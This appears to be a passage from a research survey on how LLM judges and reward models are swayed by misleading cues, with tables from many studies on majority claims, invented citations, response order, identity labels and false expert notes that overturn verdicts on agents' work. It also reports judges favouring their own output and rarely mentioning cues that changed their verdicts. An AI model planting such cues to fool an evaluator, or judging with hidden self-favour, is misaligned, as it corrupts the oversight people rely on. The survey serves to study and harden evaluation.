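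| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

Llama-3.1-8B was the only judge with no clear change in its scores, and Llama-3.3-70B's change was too small to matter in practice. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell furthest, but its effect size (d) is smaller than GPT-4.1's because its scores varied more. A small change in the average score can change many decisions if scores lie close to the pass mark. Gemma-2-9B's average fell by only 0.07, yet its pass rate fell by 5.7 points.

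The effect also varied by type of task, with scores falling by about 0.3 on average for summaries, creative writing and factual questions, but by only 0.05 for code review. The many repeated runs make each average precise for these 20 answers, but they are a small sample of what judges grade. The intervals reflect how much the effect varied from task to task.

It is unclear whether the value of the earlier score lowered the later scores. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told the answer was a revision, and 4.36 when given an earlier score. The probabilities it assigned to each possible digit were almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary task, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one, which is closer to the anchoring that Tversky and Kahneman described.

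The study didn't test an irrelevant number, such as a file number, and the earlier score always appeared with an attempt number. It also used only failing scores, so it can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new score as much as a failing one lowers it. Results from Brown and colleagues suggest it might not. On four of the five datasets they used to test judges that assess agents, claims that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than matching claims of success did.

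The 20 answers had no gold scores, so the lower scores were not necessarily less accurate. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 441 marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. An older classifier had already labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 wrongly.

For the 219 messages, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as the earlier verdict. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the wrong label it had been shown on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without the cue. For the other 222, they showed it the classifier's actual mistake. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these mistakes without seeing the earlier label, but only 25 after seeing it. This part of the study shows that the earlier labels made GPT-4.1 less accurate as well as less consistent, though it covers only one model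 and one kind of message. All the earlier labels were wrong, so it does not measure how much a correct one would have helped.

### The same question in positive and negative form

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked judges a question and then its opposite, such as "is the following TEXT toxic?" and "is the following TEXT non-toxic?" A consistent judge answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other. If it gives the same answer to both, one must be wrong, so researchers can detect the error without knowing the correct answer. Unlike adding an irrelevant fact, reversing the question changes the correct answer, but the judge's assessment of the text should stay the same.

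The paper, from January 2026, covers 14 judges and four tasks: whether an answer is true, whether a response gives real help with a forbidden goal, whether a text is toxic, and whether a sentence is grammatical. The forbidden-goal task had 300 items and the others had 1,000 each. The table shows the percentage of items on which the judge gave contradictory verdicts.

| Judge | Average | Lowest task | Highest task |
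|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | 3.2 (toxicity) | 6.8 (grammar) |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 2.1 (toxicity) | 10.7 (forbidden goals) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0 | 2.9 (grammar) | 11.0 (forbidden goals) |
| o4-mini | 7.6 | 3.5 (toxicity) | 11.7 (forbidden goals) |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 5.5 (toxicity) | 10.2 (forbidden goals) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 3.2 (toxicity) | 15.5 (truth) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0 | 2.8 (toxicity) | 11.9 (truth) |
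| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.2 | 4.1 (grammar) | 10.5 (truth) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.7 | 5.7 (toxicity) | 32.7 (forbidden goals) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 7.4 (toxicity) | 41.1 (forbidden goals) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4 | 4.3 (grammar) | 70.9 (toxicity) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.7 | 20.2 (grammar) | 67.0 (truth) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5 | 44.9 (toxicity) | 84.7 (truth) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3 | 34.2 (toxicity) | 91.6 (grammar) |

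Random answers would produce contradictions half the time, and Qwen 2.5 3B did worse because it often answered "no" whatever the question. Larger models were generally more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items, while the smaller 7B version did so on only 5.7%. A judge can therefore have a weakness on one task that it does not show on the other three.

Random variation between runs explains little of this, at least for GPT-5-mini. When Hwang and colleagues ran identical prompts three times, the model's answers disagreed on 0.8% of items, compared with an average of 5.7% when they reversed the question.

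A contradiction may mean that the judge agreed with whatever the question suggested, which would produce two "yes" answers, or that it lost track of the word "not". GPT-5 answered "no" slightly more often than it should have, and its figures imply that about 3.7% of items drew two "no" answers and about 1.0% drew two "yes" answers. Agreement with the question therefore explains few of GPT-5's contradictions. Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite pattern, with about 6.6% double "yes" and 1.8% double "no".

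### How rarely judges mention the cue

A developer may be able to catch these effects by reading the judge's explanations if they mention the label. Marioriyad and colleagues measured how often this happened, and the table gives the percentages for two kinds of label.

| Judge | Date: explanations | Date: stories | Education: explanations | Education: stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
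| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 0 | 58 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57 | 5 | 76 | 13 |

Dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the stories by 71 points, the largest such shift, but the model never mentioned a date. Gemma and Qwen3 often mentioned the labels when judging explanations but rarely when judging stories, although the labels still affected their verdicts.

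Judges also mentioned labels that had little or no effect. On the explanations, Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its replies and Gemma in 25%, but their verdicts shifted by only −3 and 0 points. In these tests, whether a judge mentioned a label was a poor guide to how much the label affected its verdict. The format may have encouraged judges to leave labels out, since it asked for the verdict first and then for a brief reason.

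Gupta and colleagues searched for words such as "retrain", "decommission", "permanently", "production" and "consequence" in the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before its verdict. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments where the prompt included a note about consequences, but the appendix accounts for only about 3,460 such judgments.

A count of zero is also surprising, because "production" and "consequence" are ordinary words in a discussion of drugs, weapons or fraud, and some replies should have matched by accident even if the judge never considered the note. The search may have failed, or the saved replies may not have included the reasoning, so the result needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence that the judge did not mention the note.

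In the study by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-5 contradicted itself about a response that described how to steal from a charity. When asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered "no" because the description was too vague. When asked whether the same response avoided concrete guidance, it again answered "no", this time because setting up a fake charity was a specific tactic. Either explanation would look reasonable to a developer who had seen only one of the two prompts, so reading one explanation alone can be misleading.

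## How judges from different model families compare

Most of the studies described so far tested only a few judges, and each used its own items and cues. A judge in one study may therefore look steadier than a judge in another because the items differed. A fair comparison gives every judge the same items, and several groups have now done this, with as many as 21 judges.

### Judges released in 2026

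*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. Each judge saw seven sets of 500 pairs of answers. In one set, a language model had added invented citations to only the wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts with the cue present, except in the last row, which shows how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

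| What favoured the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 78.8 | 71.2 | 51.0 |
| Assertive wording | 99.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Elaborate formatting | 97.6 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Greater length | 94.0 | 95.0 | 76.4 |
| A majority claim | 95.4 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 | 86.2 | 78.9 |
| Same verdict in both orders | 87.4 | 80.0 | 83.7 |

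Claude scored highest on six of the seven tests. gpt-oss-120b led by one point on the seventh, length, but that could be due to chance. Of the other two judges, gpt-oss-120b did far better than Gemma on the citation and length tests, but slightly worse on the majority-claim and answer-order tests.

Yin and colleagues do not report accuracy without the cues, so a low score could mean that the questions were hard. However, the tests of citations and assertive wording both used TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. Gemma was right 92.8% of the time when the wrong answer was worded assertively, but only 51.0% of the time, about the rate of guessing, when it included citations. Gemma could evidently answer most of these questions, so the citations probably caused most of the difference.

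*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from six developers, including three released in early 2026: Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5. The models mostly answered multiple-choice questions rather than judging, and the prompt included a line that favoured one option. In the last test, they judged pairs of responses after the user had stated a preference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the six largest models, with each figure based on 200 items.

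| Model | Majority claim | Expert claim | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion, factual question | User's opinion, pair of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 88.0 | 42.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5 | 75.5 | 95.0 | 81.5 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 78.0 | 93.5 | 59.5 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 | 50.5 | 93.5 | 62.5 | 31.0 |
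| GLM-5 | 72.5 | 59.0 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 45.0 |

GLM-5 scores lowest of the six models when the prompt includes the majority claim, and highest when it includes the user's opinion on a factual question. GPT-4o scores lowest with the user's opinion on a factual question, but highest when the opinion is about a pair of responses. The last column is the closest to ordinary judging, and five of the six models scored worse there than random choice would, so they must often have sided with the user. With 200 items, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but these reversals are much larger.

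Brown and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b access to the files and databases that an agent had worked on, so they could check the result. Every judge still reversed some correct verdicts on all five datasets after reading a false note from a "domain expert", up to 40% in the worst case. The closed and open-weight judges were about equally susceptible overall. The two Claude models reversed more correct verdicts in runs where they investigated for longer, while the two open-weight models reversed fewer. Both patterns are weak (correlations from −0.27 to +0.23), and judges may investigate for longer because the case is hard.

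The order effect varies as much within one company's models as between companies. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on pairs of responses shown in both orders. A judge with no order effect would choose the first response half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points from half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points from it. A larger or more expensive model is not always steadier, since GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points from half and GPT-5.4-mini only 1.3. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning for several models, including both GPT-5.4 versions, so these figures may not hold for those models' usual settings.

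*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested the newest judges without misleading cues, comparing a base prompt with a short and a long version on about 250 items. Of the five judges below, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the second-highest accuracy with the base prompt and by far the lowest with the long prompt.

| Judge | Base prompt | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
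| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.6% | 97.2% | 82.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 97.2% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.8% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.8% | 96.0% | 93.1% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro made one error with the base prompt and 44 with the long one, and in 39 of the 44 it judged too strictly. Gemini 3.7 Flash improved with the long prompt. A developer who ranks judges with one prompt may therefore get a different ranking with another, even if neither prompt contains anything misleading.

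### How JudgeBiasBench tests a judge

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark for which Zhou and colleagues proposed the bias sensitivity rate, covers 12 cues and 18 judges. The judges are older, the latest from 2025, but the benchmark includes clean verdicts and counts of flips in both directions, which tests of newer judges mostly lack.

The items come from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of instructions, each with two responses and a human judgment of which is better. Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs for each cue. For the seven style cues, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses, adding the feature, such as an invented reference or confident wording, to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one.

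For the two identity cues, gender and race, the researchers put a statement such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better response. The last three cues left the responses alone:

- **Majority claim.** The prompt said that most people preferred the worse response.
- **"Wait" remark.** The better response came first, and a line between the two ("wait, wait, wait…") made the second look like a correction.
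- **Order.** The worse response moved from second place to first.

Rewriting can accidentally improve the worse response. In one case, the instruction was "I want to argue with you", and rewriting turned the worse reply into a useful guide to arguing well. To catch such cases, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every pair with a style or identity cue, and kept only the 3,004 of 4,500 pairs on which it agreed with the original human verdict. Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the originally better response was still better in 97.

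The filter also removes valid items on which the cue misled Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since this strong judge resisted the cue on every remaining item, the benchmark probably understates how much these cues affect strong judges. It may also favour judges whose choices resemble Gemini's, although none of the 18 judges tested is a Gemini model.

Filtering also makes the items easier. Without cues, the four strongest general-purpose judges agreed with the human verdict on 72% to 74% of the unfiltered pairs in the majority test, but on 79% to 95% of the pairs in the nine filtered sets. Since the gold label is a human preference, some of the remaining disagreements are reasonable.

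### General-purpose judges

The next table covers the seven general-purpose models, which Zhou and colleagues used as judges without further training. The net loss is the number of verdicts that went from right to wrong minus the number that went from wrong to right, divided by the total number of items, 4,504. For o4-mini, it is (476 − 273) / 4,504, or 4.5 percentage points.

| Judge | Clean accuracy | Bias sensitivity rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
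|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 points |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 4.9 points |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 2.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% | 26.9% | 886 | 416 | 10.4 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 points |

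The two small Qwen models and GPT-3.5 Turbo are clearly less accurate and more easily misled than the other four. Among those four, the ranking depends on the measure. Kimi K2 has the highest bias sensitivity rate but the second-lowest net loss, about half that of o4-mini or DeepSeek-R1. The sensitivity rates of Kimi K2, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are too close to rank, because their 95% intervals overlap almost completely.

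Kimi K2 has a small net loss in accuracy when cues are added, but it is less accurate with cues (78.2%) than o4-mini (79.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 (78.5%) because its accuracy without cues was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most accurate with cues, at 81.8%, and also leads on every other measure.

Surprisingly many wrong verdicts became right, even though every cue in the benchmark favors the wrong choice. Some of these changes must be noise, but Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the run without cues to measure it. The filter may explain others. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the pairs after the cues were added, so the pairs that were kept are ones in which the right choice was fairly clear even with the cue. This would raise accuracy with cues and make the net loss in accuracy look too small.

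### The order changes with the cue

The overall rates average over 12 cues, and few developers face all 12. Here are the bias sensitivity rates, in percent, for six of them:

| Judge | Invented reference | Greater length | Elaborate formatting | Majority claim | "Wait" remark | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| o4-mini | 5.6 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
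| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 11.4 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 22.6 | 8.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 7.1 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 31.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 13.5 | 52.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge overall, changed 19.5% of its correct verdicts when the prompt claimed that a majority preferred the other response, compared with 8.8% for o4-mini. These rates represent about 72 and 32 verdicts, out of almost the same number of correct ones, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When the distraction was greater length, o4-mini's rate was nearly three times Claude's. Developers whose prompts contain other reviewers' opinions would therefore have reason to choose a different judge from developers whose candidate responses vary widely in length.

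Of the judges in the table, Qwen3-8B has the lowest rate with the "wait" remark, but this figure is misleading because its order effect is among the largest. In the "wait" test, the better response always came first and the remark favoured the second. A judge that always chose the first response would therefore get a perfect 0% there and 100% in the order test. Qwen3-8B's tendency to choose the first response probably kept its rate low, so the rate is weak evidence of whether it could ignore the remark.

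### Models fine-tuned as judges, and reward models

Four of the 18 judges are language models with extra training in writing verdicts, and seven are reward models. Reward models take one response at a time, so the majority claim, the "wait" remark and the order test do not apply to them, and their figures cover only the other nine cues.

| Judge | Clean accuracy | Bias sensitivity rate | Net loss |
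|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuned judges (12 cues)* | | | |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 23.9% | 14.4 points |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1% | 42.4% | 20.0 points |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6% | 38.5% | 21.0 points |
| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4% | 31.6% | 10.7 points |
| *Reward models (nine cues)* | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 14.2 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 1.5 points |
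| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.3% | 11.4% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 80.3% | 25.0% | 12.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 79.8% | 20.6% | 9.0 points |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 79.8% | 23.0% | 11.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 79.3% | 26.6% | 15.2 points |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models resist cues better than fine-tuned judges, and suggest that the extra training may encourage reliance on superficial features. Some of the results fit this conclusion. When the worse response contained more specific-looking detail, Auto-J changed 75.1% of its correct verdicts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 1.7%. But Auto-J has 13 billion parameters and the other three fine-tuned judges have 7 or 8 billion, so the comparison with models like Claude also reflects differences in scale and general ability.

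Selene is more closely comparable to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size and generation. Llama, used as a judge without extra training, had a clean accuracy of 71.2% and a bias sensitivity rate of 31.6%. Selene did better on both, but their net losses were nearly equal, 14.4 points for Selene and 14.3 for Llama. Fine-tuning for judging does not appear to have made Selene easier to mislead.

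The reward models show most clearly that clean accuracy does not predict resistance to cues. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B were right on 83.1% and 83.0% of the clean pairs, but the first had twice the bias sensitivity rate of the second and more than nine times its net loss. When the cue was greater length, their bias sensitivity rates were 38.2% and 15.5%.

The scores show the same difference. Cues reduced the average gap between the better and the worse response by about 36% for the first model (from 1.44 to 0.92) and by 7% for the second (from 9.15 to 8.54). Both models have 8 billion parameters and are built on Llama 3.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the Skywork V2 models' resistance to larger and more carefully selected training data. This explanation is plausible because the earlier Skywork model on the same base had a rate of 20.6%, but no experiment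 here changed only the data.

On the nine cues given to both reward models and general-purpose judges, the bias sensitivity rate, weighted by the number of items, is 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.1% for Kimi K2, 12.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.1% for o4-mini. The two Skywork V2 reward models, which are much smaller, fall between these at 11.4%.

The identity cues affected reward models more than the other judges. On average, the seven reward models changed 32% of their correct verdicts with the race cue and 26% with the gender cue, compared with 24% and 18% for the other 11 judges. The Tulu reward model changed 55.0% when the better response opened with a statement of the writer's race. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as discrimination, but a model that marked down any irrelevant opening would show the same effect, because the statement always appeared in the better response and had nothing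 to do with the task. A test with an equally irrelevant but neutral opening, such as "I am left-handed", would have separated the two explanations.

### One model family with reasoning on and off

Zhou and colleagues also report that reasoning models resist cues better, naming Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. But these models differ from the weaker judges in many ways besides reasoning. Kimi K2, which by default answers without writing out its reasoning first, has a sensitivity rate close to theirs and a smaller net loss than two of them.

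A better test changes the reasoning and keeps the model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small Qwen3 models, which have a switch for reasoning. The judges compared pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning tasks, and saw each pair in both orders. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points on average:

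| Task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.0 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 18.7 |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 3.5 |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 96.1% | 19.0 |

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety with or without reasoning, so reasoning did not make up for its lack of ability in those categories.

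Jayarao and colleagues tested cues only on the 4-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 sampled pairs. The distracting cue was a remark about one assistant volunteering at an animal shelter. Other cues were a claim that 90% of people preferred one assistant, the name of its maker, or a description of its gender, race or health. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same when a cue was present or the order within the pair changed.

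| Cue | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer wrong response | 73.9% | 83.5% | 9.6 |
| Order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% | 7.9 |
| Demographic label | 87.8% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| Majority claim | 86.6% | 91.8% | 5.2 |
| Distracting remark | 89.2% | 93.8% | 4.6 |
| Name of the maker | 91.2% | 93.2% | 2.0 |

Reasoning helped on average with every cue, but mostly on reasoning problems. With the distracting remark, stability rose by 12.2 points on those problems and by 0.5 on safety. When the cue named the maker, stability on difficult chat fell by 2.0 points.

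These robustness rates can't show how much of the gain comes from resisting the cue, because the clean prompt was not repeated to measure how often verdicts change without one. With reasoning on, the judge was right on 96% of reasoning problems. A judge that is nearly always right gives nearly the same verdicts every time, so its robustness rate would have risen even if the cues had no effect in either mode. The sampling settings also differed slightly, with a temperature of 0.7 without reasoning and 0.6 with it.

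Newer models show no consistent benefit of this kind, at least when answering questions rather than judging. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant context to questions for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at four levels of reasoning. GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points of accuracy with reasoning off, while its results at the other levels ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 0.6. GPT-5.5 gained 0.3 points with reasoning off and lost 0.3 to 0.5 with it on. Almost all of these changes are very small, but average accuracy can hide answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

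### Why these results do not rank model families

JudgeBiasBench includes two general-purpose models from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. The bias sensitivity rates of the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o4-mini, differ by 23 points. The four strongest judges come from four different companies and differ by only 2.2 points. The company that made a judge was therefore a much weaker predictor of its bias sensitivity than the specific model.

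Averages by company can mislead in the same way. Norman and colleagues report that three Anthropic models had an average Cohen's κ of 0.770 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.467 for three OpenAI models. Cohen's κ is 0 for chance agreement with the gold labels and 1 for perfect agreement. The Anthropic models date from October 2025 to February 2026, while the OpenAI models include GPT-4o from May 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. OpenAI's scores rose with each generation, from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, so much of the gap between the companies may be due to the age of the models. The Anthropic average also leaves out Claude Sonnet 4, an older model in the same study that scored 0.633.

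A weakness found in some models may not persist in later models from the same family. Claude 3.5 was the judge least resistant to a claim of majority support in tests by Ye and colleagues, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also resisted such claims poorly in JudgeBiasBench. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy of the three judges that Yin and colleagues tested with such a claim. The later model may be more resistant, or the test items may have been easier and the other two judges weaker.

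Which model produced the work being judged can also affect a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed fewer correct verdicts than Claude Opus 4.7 on two of the datasets used by Brown and colleagues, but Sonnet had produced the work in both. Brown and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have favoured its own output.

To show that a model family has a characteristic weakness, a study would need to test several models from each developer, matched for size and release date and run with the same reasoning settings. The models would have to judge answers that none of them wrote. The study would also need to repeat the judgments without the misleading content, to measure how much each model's verdicts vary by chance. None of these comparisons meets all of those conditions, so anyone choosing a judge has to test the exact model and settings with the kinds of misleading or distracting content that their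 prompts are likely to contain.

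## Why misleading content changes a judge's verdict

There are three main explanations for why a cue changes a verdict. A judge may add the cue to its other evidence, so that the cue decides close cases. Training may have taught the judge to use whatever its prompt contains. Or training on human preferences may have taught it to reward features that often accompany good answers, such as length and a confident tone. All three can be true at once, but they predict different results, so experiments can help show how much each one explains.

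### A cue matters more when the evidence is weak

A simple model of the first explanation uses log-odds. If a judge is right with probability p, its odds of being right are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. An accuracy of 50% gives log-odds of 0, and 95% gives 2.94. In the model, the evidence contributes an amount e and the cue contributes a pull c:

log-odds of a correct verdict = e + c with an aligned cue, or e − c with an opposed cue.

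The pull here is in units of log-odds, not percentage points. The table shows the effect of a pull of one unit.

| Accuracy without a cue | With an opposed cue | With an aligned cue |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 98.1% |
| 80% | 59.5% | 91.6% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 80.3% |

The same opposed cue lowers the first judge's accuracy by 7.5 points and the last judge's by 24.4 points, which makes the last judge wrong more often than right.

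The results that Zhao and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B have roughly this shape. These are its accuracies on code-generation pairs when a note called the wrong program "refined":

| Items | No note | With the note | Points lost | Implied pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.80% | 89.33% | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| Hard | 52.12% | 37.73% | 14.4 | 0.59 |

Accuracy fell almost six times as much on hard items as on easy ones. A constant pull explains much of this difference but not all of it, since a pull of 0.59 would have lowered accuracy on the easy items by 5.6 points.

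The mismatch could be due to chance. If the judge gave a usable verdict on about half the items at each level, as it did overall, the difference between the two pulls is about as large as its standard error. Averaging certain verdicts with guesses could also produce the mismatch. Suppose the judge is certain of 84% of the easy items and guesses on the other 16%, for an accuracy of 92%. A pull of 0.59 would not change the certain verdicts and would reduce accuracy on the guesses to 36%, so accuracy on the easy items would fall only to about 90%.

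The model fails more clearly on unit test generation. With the same note on the wrong candidate, accuracy went from 88.89% to 89.90% on easy items and from 59.24% to 59.49% on hard ones. A pull of 0.59 would have lowered accuracy on hard items to about 45%. Perhaps the word "refined" seemed less relevant to a test's expected output than to a program, but the experiment cannot show this.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how a note praising the first program's tone changed the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave to the correct program in two pairs. On the easy pair, with the correct program second, the note lowered that probability from 0.977 to 0.594, so the verdict stayed correct, but only narrowly. On the hard pair, with the correct program first, the note raised it from 0.012 to 0.707. These shifts are 3.4 and 5.3 in log-odds, compared with 1.5 for the hard pair in the other order.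 The effect of a single note can therefore vary widely, though with only two pairs, some of the variation may come from the text that the judge wrote before each verdict.

### Training to use the prompt

Language models are useful partly because they can work from text that users supply, even if it conflicts with their training. In a test of question answering, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single supplied passage in 94% to 100% of cases. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models abandoned answers learned in training more than 60% of the time after reading a passage, even an irrelevant one.

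Judges seem harder to distract than models answering questions from memory. For example, irrelevant explanations caused no notable drop in the performance of 13 safety judges. One likely reason is that much of a judge's evidence is in the prompt, which contains the candidate answers. But a judge still needs its own knowledge to recognise a false claim. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that blindly following the context could be particularly harmful when models evaluate other models.

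A judge might treat a note in the prompt as information about the candidates or as an instruction about which one to choose. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) offers indirect evidence on this by comparing base models from three families with their instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training in following users' requests. In all three families, the tuned versions accepted fewer false statements than the base models when the statements were brief and unsupported, but they were still easy to persuade when the same falsehoods came in a credible passage. The first result suggests that the training doesn't simply make models obey the prompt, since the tuned versions would then have accepted more false statements.

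This suggests that the models treat a claim more as information than as an order, weighing it partly by how well supported it looks. Their handling of wrong reference answers is consistent with this, since judges often overruled a reference that contradicted their firm knowledge, even though they were instructed to grade by it.

Most cues in judging experiments are brief and unsupported, yet many still sway the judge. This may be because a cue such as "Most reviewers preferred B" contradicts nothing the judge learned in training. A judge can use that training to reject a false statement about a famous person, but not to check what reviewers preferred. Judges may give such a cue weight because they were trained to use the prompt, but whether it changes the verdict depends on the strength of the other evidence.

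### Training on human preferences

Developers train most chat models partly on people's choices between answers. If people tend to choose longer, tidier and more confident answers, training can reward those features along with the quality they usually accompany. A judge built on such a model may then prefer a padded answer even when the prompt contains no misleading note. In JudgeBiasBench, greater length caused errors in one reward model more than twice as often as in another built on the same base model, which suggests that training affects how susceptible a judge is to length.

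Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They collected answers to 4,500 questions and gave each answer favourable and unfavourable versions of seven cues without changing its factual content. Seven judges from 2024 and 2025 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the changes in score for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave an average score of 5.84 without a cue.

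| Cue (favourable or unfavourable) | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers liked or disliked the answer | −0.46 | −1.56 | 1.10 |
| Carefully revised, or raw AI output | +0.77 | −0.57 | 1.34 |
| Author from a favoured or disfavoured group | −0.19 | −0.94 | 0.75 |
| Added citations, or "citation needed" marks | +0.02 | −0.79 | 0.81 |
| Slightly longer or shorter | +0.16 | −0.60 | 0.76 |
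| Attributed to GPT-4 or GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 | 0.39 |
| Scholarly or emotional wording | +0.17 | −0.07 | 0.24 |

Longer answers, citations and scholarly wording each raised the judge's scores by less than 0.2 points, while most unfavourable versions lowered them by far more. The other six judges showed the same imbalance. The judges therefore seem more likely to have learned to mark down signs of poor quality than to reward signs of good quality.

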